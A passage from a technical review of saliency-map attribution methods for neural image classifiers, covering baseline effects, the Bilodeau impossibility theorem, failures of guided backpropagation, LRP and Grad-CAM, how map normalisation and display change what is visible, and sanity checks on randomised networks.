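wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b,

so every activation stays the same. Both networks have the same weights apart from these biases, the same outputs and gradients for every digit, and an accuracy of 98.3 per cent. Any difference between their maps must therefore come from the attribution rule.

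| Rule | Are the two maps the same? |
| --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | yes |
| Gradient × input | no |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of all zeros | no |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of the darkest pixel value | yes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | no |

Gradient × input assigns 0 to the black background in the first encoding and to the fully white ink in the second. SmoothGrad behaves like the attribution rule it averages.

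Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the images by a pattern instead of a constant. To make gradient × input produce a chosen picture ŝ for one digit, they set the shift, pixel by pixel, to

m = ŝ / (∂f/∂x) − x.

The shifted input is then ŝ divided by the gradient, so multiplying it by the gradient gives ŝ. When ŝ was a hand-drawn cat and the shift was limited to ±0.3 to keep the digit visible, the cat appeared in the explanation of the digit. It also appeared in integrated gradients with either baseline.

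For integrated gradients, adding the same cat to the black baseline cancels the pattern and restores the original map. The experiment therefore shows that "zero" and "black" can mean different things and that the map depends on which one the software uses as its baseline, but it does not show a fault in the averaging of gradients. For standardised photographs, a baseline of zeros is an image of average colour, so pixels of that colour receive zero attribution.

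### Effects that cancel

Because integrated gradients must add up to the change in output, opposing effects along the path can cancel. Suppose a medical model's risk score is the distance of blood sugar from a healthy level of 5,

S = |x − 5| = ReLU(x − 5) + ReLU(5 − x).

For a patient at 10 and a baseline of 0, the score is 5 at both ends of the path. The gradient is −1 over the first half and 1 over the second, so its average is 0 and the attribution is also 0. Yet blood sugar is the only input, and lowering it to 5 would remove all of the risk. The plain gradient at 10 is 1, so in this case the simpler rule detects a feature that integrated gradients miss.

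Attributions can also cancel after the rule has computed them. A colour pixel has three attributions, one for each colour channel, and Sturmfels and colleagues add them together before drawing the map. A pixel with attributions of 0.3 for red, −0.3 for green and 0 for blue would then be black.

SmoothGrad in its signed form has a similar problem. Suppose a score is highest when a stroke has a brightness of 0.5:

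S = 1 − |x − 0.5|.

At x = 0.5, noise puts about half the copies on the rising side, with slope 1, and half on the falling side, with slope −1. The signed average is close to 0, even though making the stroke 0.3 lighter or darker would lower the score by 0.3. Averaging the absolute slopes instead gives 1.

Averaging absolute slopes keeps noise that signed averaging removes. If an irrelevant pixel's slope is randomly 1 or −1, the signed average over 50 noisy copies will typically be about 0.14 in size, while the absolute average stays at 1. However, signed averaging also removes features that are already at their best value.

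### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a result about what such scores can reveal, which applies to every attribution rule that is complete and linear. A rule is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline distribution. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), then feature j gets the attribution that fⱼ alone would give it. Both properties hold for integrated gradients and for SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others.

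The theorem is about a feature's effect within a distance δ of its current value xⱼ, and it makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in some interval wider than xⱼ ± δ, and the baseline has some probability of falling in the part of that interval outside xⱼ ± δ.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside xⱼ ± δ with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough for piecewise linear behaviour.

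Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any number φ, some model has that behaviour near xⱼ and an attribution of exactly φ. Three functions of one input illustrate this at x = 1, with a baseline of 0 and δ = 0.2.

| Model | Behaviour between 0.8 and 1.2 | Gradient at 1 | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: zero everywhere | flat | 0 | 0 |
| B: −1.25x up to 0.8, then 5(x − 1) | steep | 5 | 0 |
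| C: 1.25x up to 0.8, then 1 | flat | 0 | 1 |

For a model with one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 0 for both A and B. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether the model ignores the feature or responds to it strongly. The plain gradient distinguishes A from B but not A from C, another case of saturation.

The main theorem follows from two models that have the same attribution but different local behaviours, such as "flat" and "steep". A test that uses only the attribution to decide between the behaviours gets the same input for both models, so it returns "steep" with the same probability h for each. It is right about the steep model with probability h and about the flat one with probability 1 − h. The guaranteed success rates for the two behaviours therefore add up to at most 1, the total that a coin toss achieves.

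Because of this theorem, we cannot infer from a zero attribution that the output does not respond to the feature near this input, or from a large attribution that it responds strongly. Bilodeau and colleagues found the first inference in a study of cancer trials, which interpreted near-zero Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP estimates) as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which they prove is perfectly reliable for small enough changes.

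The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce a model like B. For linear models, the attributions are reliable. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can also mislead for the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x. With a drawn from a normal distribution, x = 1 and a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

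They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. In one task, they used the size of a feature's attribution to predict whether varying that feature by up to a tenth of its range would have an effect among the largest 20 per cent. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than chance on almost all datasets. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a local linear method called LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

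The image result weakens the case for plain gradients as much as for integrated gradients. But it is about single pixels, and changing one pixel barely affects an image classifier. It doesn't measure how well the scores of a whole region predict the effect of changing that region.

### Answering a different question

Defenders of integrated gradients can accept the theorem without taking it as a criticism. The scores divide up the change in output between baseline and input, and they are not meant to predict the effect of moving a feature slightly from its current value. Model B has the same output at 0 and at 1, so a score of 0 is correct for that change. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that when methods disagree, asking which one is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

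*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that completeness contradicts a local version of sensitivity, which requires a feature to get zero if small changes in it have no effect. For the car with two visible wheels, local sensitivity would require both wheels to get zero, while completeness would require their attributions to total 1.

The defence is sound, but it does not justify reading a faint map as a failure to learn. If a zero means only that a feature's share of the change from a particular baseline is nil, the network may still use the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding on the exact question and then, where possible, answering it by running the model on changed inputs.

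### Guided backpropagation copies the image

Some rules change the backward pass, mostly to get cleaner saliency maps. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient through a ReLU only if the neuron was active. Deconvolution instead passes it on only if the gradient is positive, and guided backpropagation requires both conditions.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why the results look so good. In a small example of the mechanism, an image patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and four filters have weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter feeds two ReLU neurons with output weights 1 and −1. Their contributions always cancel, so the network outputs 0 for every image.

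On this patch, the first two filters are active. The ordinary gradient adds up their weights with both signs and gets (0, 0), which is correct for a network that ignores its input. Guided backpropagation drops the neurons with negative output weights and gets

(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0),

which is the patch itself, twice as bright. A filter is active when it points in roughly the same direction as the patch, so adding up many active filters with positive weights tends to give the patch back.

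Nie and colleagues prove that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image whichever class the map is computed for, while the ordinary gradient gives random noise. Fewer filters are needed when each one is small. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to get the error below 0.1.

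In a trained network, the guided map recovers only part of the image, because the filters no longer point in all directions and patches that activate none of them disappear. When VGG-16 was given a photograph of a tabby cat, the ordinary saliency map changed greatly with the chosen class, but the guided map stayed almost the same. A dark area in a guided map may therefore be one where the image has little that the filters respond to, and is very weak evidence about the class.

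### Relevance propagation loses the later layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses contributions instead of derivatives. It divides a logit's value among the neurons in the layer below, according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. On ordinary ReLU networks, the simplest form of LRP gives the same result as gradient × input. A popular variant, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions.

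*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that where the relevance starts matters less and less as this variant passes it down through the layers. Suppose every layer has two neurons. At each step down, the left neuron passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the left neuron below, and the right neuron passes 40 per cent of its relevance to that same neuron. Both pass the rest to the right neuron below. The table compares starting with all the relevance on the left and starting with all of it on the right.

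| Layers passed | Share on the left, starting left | Share on the left, starting right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

After five layers the two maps are almost identical. In general, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix maps every starting vector to a multiple of the same vector, so changing the class can only rescale the map or flip its sign.

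Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network, using 200 images. For one photograph, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same. Most of the other modified rules they tested had the same weakness. DeepLIFT did not, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged too.

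The last layers of a network combine hidden features into a decision. If a saliency map barely depends on those layers, a faint region can show that earlier layers respond to something in that part of the image, but not whether the decision uses that feature.

### Grad-CAM: lost evidence and a view through a wall

Grad-CAM's last step sets negative totals to zero, so evidence against a class looks the same as no evidence. If a classifier has learned that a closed top counts against a digit being a 4, the closed top can be black on the map for "4" and bright on the map for "9".

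Averaging the gradient over the whole grid causes further errors, because the same filter response can matter in one place but not in another.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter response | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient of the logit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient of 1 × response) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Each cell's own gradient × response | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

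The logit does not depend on the bottom half, but Grad-CAM makes the bottom left cell the brightest. If the bottom gradients were −2 instead of 0, the average would be 0 and this filter would contribute nothing to the map, even though the logit would then depend on every cell.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested this on a realistic network in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (IJCAI 2025). They modified VGG16 by fixing at zero all the weights that connect the lower part of the last feature maps to the classifier, so the bottom 54 rows of the image, 24 per cent of its area, could not affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network had a top-5 accuracy of 87.0 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent without this modification.

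They made test images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part. For each map, they measured the ℓ2 norm over the hidden part as a percentage of the map's total ℓ2 norm.

| Method | Two photographs combined | Generated images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
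| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The correct value is 0. A uniform map would score about 49, the square root of 0.24, so Grad-CAM favours the visible part but still puts a good deal of brightness on the part that cannot affect the network's output. EigenCAM does no better than a uniform map. HiResCAM, which uses each cell's own gradient as in the last row of the small example, makes no error here.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image contains any activity, hidden or not. Both bright and dark areas can therefore mislead, and a Grad-CAM map with a bright background and a dimmer object does not show that the network relies on the background.

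### Three rules on the same brain scans

A brain imaging study shows how much the choice of rule can change a result. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict cognitive test scores from MRI measurements of children aged about ten. They then applied signed plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients to the same networks and the same children's data.

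Attribution sizes from integrated gradients and gradient × input had a correlation of at least 0.96 in every configuration examined. Plain gradients ranked features differently. For crystallized cognition (accumulated knowledge), their correlation with integrated gradients was −0.35, so features that ranked high under one rule tended to rank somewhat lower under the other.

The close agreement between the other two rules is weak evidence that either is right. With a baseline of zero, both multiply by the input's distance from zero, and for a linear model they would agree exactly. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement does not validate the explanations, but they still average all three rules into one score, which counts the two similar rules separately.

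Their way of averaging probably widened the gap. They averaged the signed attributions over the children in each test group before taking absolute values, which they note allows positive and negative values to cancel. They had also standardised most inputs, so that zero is the average in the training data. Suppose the prediction rises by 0.5 per unit of some brain measurement, and half the children are at 1 and half at −1. Gradient × input gives 0.5 for the first half and −0.5 for the second, which average to 0, and integrated gradients give the same result. The plain gradient gives 0.5 for every child. A measurement that affects every child's prediction can therefore score zero under two of the three rules.

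## How normalisation and display change what a map shows

An attribution rule returns an array of numbers, often signed and with three values per pixel. Most software turns this array into a picture by combining the colour channels, keeping or dropping the sign, clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest to between 0 and 1. It may then smooth or enlarge the result before applying a colour scale. The rescaling step is called map normalisation. Unlike input normalisation, it happens after the backward pass, so it cannot affect the gradients, but it can change which of them are visible in the picture.

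### One outlier among four pixels

Suppose four pixels have gradient magnitudes of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 2.00. Min–max scaling subtracts the smallest value from each and divides by the range, which here is 1.98. Screens usually have 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 255.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient magnitude | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| After min–max scaling | 0 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 1 |
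| Screen level | 0 | 1 | 4 | 255 |
| Clipped at 0.05, then min–max scaling | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Screen level | 0 | 85 | 255 | 255 |

Without clipping, the first three pixels all look black, although the output is 2.5 times as sensitive to the third as to the first. Clipping makes their order visible, but the third and fourth pixels now look equal even though they differ by a factor of 40.

Multiplying all four gradients by 10⁻⁹ leaves both pictures unchanged, because the minimum and the range shrink by the same factor. A map scaled by its own minimum and range always has at least one pixel at full brightness, unless all its values are equal. If such a map looks nearly black, it is usually because a few values are much larger than the rest. The picture doesn't show whether the rest are small in absolute terms.

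A vivid map can consist entirely of rounding errors. Suppose a network computes the same quantity along two routes and subtracts one from the other. The true gradient is zero, but in 32-bit arithmetic, terms near 1 that should cancel can leave remainders of about 10⁻⁷. Min–max scaling then stretches these remainders over the full display range. Very small gradients can also be real, however. A confident classifier's probability gradients may be around 10⁻⁹, and the ratios between pixels can still be accurate. Recomputing the map in 64-bit arithmetic helps to tell the two cases apart, because only a pattern made of rounding errors will change.

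Some programs add a small constant to the range to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 10⁻⁸ and the four pixel values are multiplied by 10⁻⁹, the brightest pixel would reach only 0.17 instead of 1.

### How much an unclipped scale hides

Outliers like the 2.00 are common in real maps. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels have much higher gradients than the average, and found that capping them at the 99th percentile was enough. Without this step, they write, maps "may end up almost entirely black". In a 224 × 224 pixel map, the cap gives about 500 pixels the same full brightness.

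Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, measured how much of the attribution is hidden when a map is drawn on a linear scale. They computed integrated gradients for a photograph that GoogLeNet had classified as a fireboat. Without clipping, the map looked much like one showing only the top 500 of about a million pixels, and those 500 pixels held 7.7 per cent of the total attribution. Across 63 images and three attribution rules, a map would have to show about 150,000 pixels to cover 80 per cent of the total.

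They also ranked the fireboat's positive pixels from highest to lowest and found the pixel where the running total reached 75 per cent of their sum. The highest value was about 25 times this pixel's, so the pixel appears near screen level 10, which is hard to distinguish from black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to 5 and raised the pixel to about level 50.

In a medical example from the same study, a network correctly graded a retinal photograph as severe diabetic retinopathy. The unclipped map did not highlight many of the small haemorrhages and aneurysms, but a map clipped at the 30th and 95th percentiles did. Two ophthalmologists preferred the clipped map. This is a single image, and their preference shows only that the map matched their own knowledge, not that the network used those lesions. Still, the lesions were dark in the unclipped map because of its colour scale,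 so their darkness was not evidence that the network had missed them.

Clipping low values can darken most of a map. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets every value below the 80th percentile to the lower bound, so about four fifths of each map is black regardless of what the network has learned. Capping high values at the 99th percentile can also erase a very sparse map, because that percentile is zero if fewer than 1 per cent of the pixels have a nonzero magnitude.

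### Colour channels and sign

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of combining a pixel's three channel values: the mean, the maximum, the largest magnitude (which Simonyan and colleagues used) and the root mean square.

| Gradients for red, green, blue | Mean | Maximum | Largest magnitude | Root mean square |
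| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, −0.5, −0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Taking the mean makes the first pixel's channels cancel out. Tětková and colleagues tried the four rules for combining channels on networks that detected two kinds of damage in barley grains with about 96 per cent accuracy. No rule was best for every attribution method. The root mean square gave the best overall match with marks that a person had drawn on the grains. The choice of rule affected how well some methods, including plain gradients, matched those marks.

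If the combined values still have a sign, min–max scaling can be badly misleading. Gradients of −2, 0 and 0.5 become 0, 0.8 and 1, so the pixel with the strongest effect is black and the one with no effect is bright. Setting negative values to zero also makes the strongest pixel black. Taking absolute values keeps it bright but loses the direction of the effect. A scale with two colours and a neutral shade at zero shows both the strength and the direction of the effect.

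The usefulness of a gradient's sign depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues note that MNIST digits are always white, so a positive gradient there is a positive signal for the class. On ImageNet, they got clearer maps from absolute values. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues found that negative attributions often lie next to positive ones along the same edge, where they add little, but that sometimes a whole object counts against the class. They recommend showing both signs first and hiding the negative values only if they are redundant. They also warn that dropping the sign can make maps from very different networks look alike, which matters for tests on randomised networks.

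Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, tested this more systematically. They took five gradient-based methods and made versions of each that used only positive gradients, only negative gradients, or absolute values. They scored these versions with two measures, the insertion score and their own metric, RCAP. The insertion score tracks the network's confidence as pixels return to a blank image in order of rank. RCAP takes the top-ranked pixels' share of the map's total, multiplies it by the network's confidence when given only those pixels, and averages the result over several cut-offs. The table gives each version's score divided by the original method's, averaged over the five methods.

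| Images | Measure | Positive only | Negative only | Absolute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | RCAP | 1.71 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| | insertion | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Skin lesions | RCAP | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | insertion | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Photographs of places | RCAP | 2.26 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| | insertion | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.12 |

Huang and Liu conclude that the magnitude of both positive and negative gradients matters. The insertion scores support this modestly, since maps made from negative gradients alone lost only 2 per cent. A display that discards negative values can therefore remove pixels that are nearly as good at locating what the network relies on. The doubling of RCAP is harder to interpret. RCAP is designed for maps scaled to between 0 and 1. Scaling a signed map this way can turn zero into a medium grey, which gives the background a large share of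 the total. Any of the three changes would lower that share, which may be why even the negative gradients improved RCAP on two of the datasets.

A recent study of gaze found the opposite of what Huang and Liu would predict. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) computed attributions for image regions in four versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and tested whether they predicted where people look. All four models showed a consistent effect when negative scores were discarded. Three did when all the scores were shifted so that the lowest was zero, two did with softmax, and none did with unnormalised scores. The same attributions therefore led to a positive or a null result depending on the normalisation, although they were not plain input-gradient maps.

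### Maximum, sum and second moment

Dividing a saliency map by a single positive number keeps the ratios between pixels but discards the map's overall magnitude. The choice of number determines which property becomes equal across maps. If two maps have the same positive total, but one spreads it evenly across all pixels and the other concentrates it in a single pixel, dividing each map by its maximum makes their peaks equal but gives the evenly spread map a larger total.

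| Divide by | Even map (1, 1, 1, 1) | Concentrated map (0, 0, 0, 4) | Made equal across maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | the brightest pixel |
| Sum | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | the total |
| Root of the second moment | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | the average squared distance from zero |

Dividing a saliency map by its sum makes each pixel's value a share of the total, so a feature spread over many pixels looks faint, and so does every pixel of a high-resolution map. The sum has to be of absolute values because signed attributions can add up to zero.

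Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, use the second moment to compare maps numerically. They divide each value A(i, j) of a map with H × W pixels by

√( (1/HW) · Σ A(i, j)² ).

They prefer this to the standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's mean, because zero stands for no contribution while the mean attribution has no particular meaning. The same objection applies to z-score normalisation, which subtracts the mean, so a pixel with no attribution no longer has a value of zero. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) includes z-score normalisation among its options for merging maps from different methods.

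Binder and colleagues object to normalising a map by its maximum because the maximum depends on one extreme pixel and so varies a lot. It also tends to grow with the number of pixels. The largest of 784 random draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.2 on average, and the largest of 50,176 is about 4.2, so pure noise normalised this way looks fainter at a higher resolution. Binder and colleagues accept the maximum for pictures, but call normalising for viewing and normalising for comparison "non-equivalent goals".

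Benchmarks often remove the scale on purpose. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares attribution methods across several types of image classifier, takes absolute values and applies min–max scaling to every map, so that its metrics measure where the relevance lies. This is reasonable for ranking methods, but the scaled maps no longer show whether any attribution was near zero.

### Separate and shared scales

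Suppose network A has gradient magnitudes of 0, 1 and 2 at three pixels, and network B has 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The two maps are identical if each is scaled to its own maximum. On a shared scale from 0 to 2, B's pixels have screen levels of 0, 1 and 3 out of 255, so its whole map looks black.

The shared scale correctly shows that B's output is less sensitive than A's to small changes in the input. But B could be A with every logit divided by 100, which changes no decisions. Separate scales are better for comparing patterns, and a shared scale is better for comparing sizes, provided that the input units and logit scales match. Both versions are easy to print.

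The case for a shared scale is stronger when comparing maps of several images from one network. Tětková and colleagues argue that separate scales make maps look equally important even if their magnitudes differ drastically. They normalise by the 99th percentile of the whole set rather than the maximum, because a single image with very large gradients could otherwise turn all the other maps black.

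Scaling maps separately causes a different error when one is subtracted from another. To compare two classes in the same photograph, Smilkov and colleagues scaled each class's map to between 0 and 1 and then took the difference. Suppose the cat gradients at three pixels are 0, 2 and 4, and the dog gradients are 0, 0.1 and 0.1. After scaling, they are 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, 1, 1, so subtracting dog from cat gives −0.5 at the second pixel, which appears to favour the dog. Without scaling, the gradient of the logit difference at that pixel is 1.9 in favour of the cat.

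### Smoothing, enlarging and looking

Smoothing dims thin features more than broad ones. Averaging over a 5 × 5 pixel window reduces a line one pixel wide from 1 to 0.2 and an isolated pixel from 1 to 0.04, but leaves the middle of a large bright patch at 1. If an edge has positive gradients on one side and equal negative gradients on the other, smoothing before taking absolute values can cancel them out. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues use a related operation to remove small stray spots, but acknowledge that a network might really depend on a texture that looks like noise.

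Enlarging a map makes it look more detailed than it is. The usual Grad-CAM recipe, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes it, ends by scaling the map to between 0 and 1, enlarging it and laying it over the image. When a 14 × 14 grid is enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers a 16 × 16 pixel block, so the exact outline of a dark area comes mostly from interpolation.

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) found that display style also significantly affected whether people judged a Grad-CAM map to line up with an object. They compared black-and-white masks, contour lines and heatmaps. People were more likely to accept maps whose values were nearly all high or low, and they accepted maps that covered too much of the image more readily than maps that covered too little of the object. Strong clipping pushes values towards the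 two extremes, so it may well make a map more convincing without any change in the network.

### What to print beside a map

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. To check a claim that a region is "near zero", a reader needs the following figures in particular. The example values are for an invented map of a handwritten 4.

| Figure | Example | What a reader can check |
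| --- | --- | --- |
| Output differentiated, and its value | logit for 4 minus logit for 9, equal to 1.5 | whether confidence or a shift of all logits could have blanked the map |
| Input units and resolution | brightness from 0 to 1, 28 × 28 pixels | what size of change the gradient refers to |
| Raw range before rescaling | magnitudes: median 0.03, 99th percentile 0.8, maximum 2.0 | whether dark means small or only smaller than an outlier |
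| Numerical precision | 32-bit, with the same pattern in 64-bit | whether the values are rounding errors |
| Sign, channel, clipping and smoothing rules | absolute values, one channel, clipped at the 99th percentile, no smoothing | which values the display removed or merged |
| Colour scale | black at 0, white at 0.8, shared by both panels | whether two maps are comparable in size |

Suppose the cross-bar of this 4 covers 20 pixels, each with a gradient magnitude of 0.03. The bar has a screen level of about 10 with clipping and 4 without, so it looks almost black either way. But if the raw gradients are all positive, then by a linear estimate, darkening the bar from 1 to 0 would lower the logit difference by 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, or 40 per cent of the margin between the two digits.

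## Maps from untrained and randomised networks

A faint map counts as evidence that a network has not learned a feature only if faint maps are more common among networks that have not learned it than among networks that have. The likelihood ratio measures this:

LR = P(faint map | feature not learned) / P(faint map | feature learned).

The odds after seeing the map are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the map is not evidence either way. If it is below 1, a faint map is evidence that the network learned the feature. The probabilities in this table are invented.

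| Faint if not learned | Faint if learned | Ratio | "Not learned", starting from 50% | "Not learned", starting from 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 32% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 7% |
| 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 38% | 3% |

The last column applies to a network whose high accuracy already makes it likely that it learned the feature. For such a network, even a ratio of 9 leaves the probability of "not learned" at only 32 per cent.

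Confident softmax outputs, gradient penalties and saturation make faint maps more common among networks that have learned the feature, which lowers the ratio. To estimate the probability of a faint map when a network has not learned the feature, we need maps from networks that have learned nothing.

### Gradients before training

An untrained network usually has a nonzero saliency map because its weights start at random values. A common scheme, He initialisation, gives each weight a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron. About half of the ReLUs are active on a given image, which halves the squared norm of the gradient at each layer, and the factor of 2 in the variance offsets this. In a wide, fully connected network, the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels therefore has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.4, regardless of the number of layers. For a 784-pixel digit,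 that is about 0.05 per pixel.

Other starting weights give very different values. In a network with layers of 784, 2,500, 1,500 and 10 neurons, drawing every weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a gradient norm of about 0.03, some 50 times smaller. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that the output of a fully randomised ResNet-50 no longer depended on the image regions that two perturbation methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, switch on and off, so both methods gave constant maps. How faint an untrained network's map is thus depends largely on how its starting weights were chosen.

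### Why random filters trace edges

A map from an untrained network can also look meaningful. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues explain this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) with a network that slides one random 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights applied to it at positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform area, the ReLU is either active everywhere or inactive everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, the ReLU is active at only some positions, so the gradient changes.

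A one-dimensional version with the filter (−2, 1, 2) shows the effect. The response at each position is −2 times the pixel on the left, plus the pixel itself, plus 2 times the pixel on the right. The brightness stays constant beyond both ends of the row.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
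| ReLU active? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The map is brightest around the edge between pixels 4 and 5, even though the filter is untrained. If the filter's weights summed to a negative number, the ReLU would be off in both uniform areas and the map would be completely black there. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the same thing happens in networks with many layers.

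Some evidence suggests that saliency maps from untrained and randomised networks contain useful information about the image. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps from a completely randomised ResNet34 were slightly better than random noise for selecting which parts of ImageNet photographs to delete.

### The sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues investigated which attribution methods respond to what a network has learned. Their first test replaced trained weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. In the cascading version, they randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output layer back to the first. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

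Their second test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7. They trained networks on these labels until they got more than 95 per cent of the training examples right. Networks can do this only by memorising the examples, and their accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. They then compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels.

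The weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with 93.9 per cent top-5 accuracy, had 17 steps. Both tests also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained separately on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The MNIST versions had accuracies of 99.2 and 98.7 per cent.

To compare two maps, they used four measures:

- the Spearman rank correlation of the signed attributions, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order;
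- the same correlation after taking absolute values;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps;
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which describe the directions of local edges in each map.

| Rule | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | changes | changes substantially |
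| Grad-CAM | changes | changes, with more disconnected regions |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | signs change, outline of the object remains | signs change, outline of the digit remains |
| Guided backpropagation | no change | changes visibly, but still marks most of the digit as positive |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass their randomisation tests, while guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM fail. For a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map with trained and with random weights. This failure is expected because guided backpropagation partly copies its input.

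Plain gradients are therefore sensitive to training. But passing both tests shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that anyone can read learned features from it. A rule that computed the gradient and then shuffled the pixels in an order that depended on the weights would pass both tests, but its maps would be useless. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

The tests also don't measure a map's overall magnitude, the property that matters most when a map is faint. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to between −1 and 1 before comparing them, and a rank correlation ignores scale anyway. Their results show that the pattern of a gradient map changes when the weights are randomised, but not whether the map becomes fainter.

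### Signs and shared zeros

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, claimed more broadly that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In their reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed the similarity for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis.

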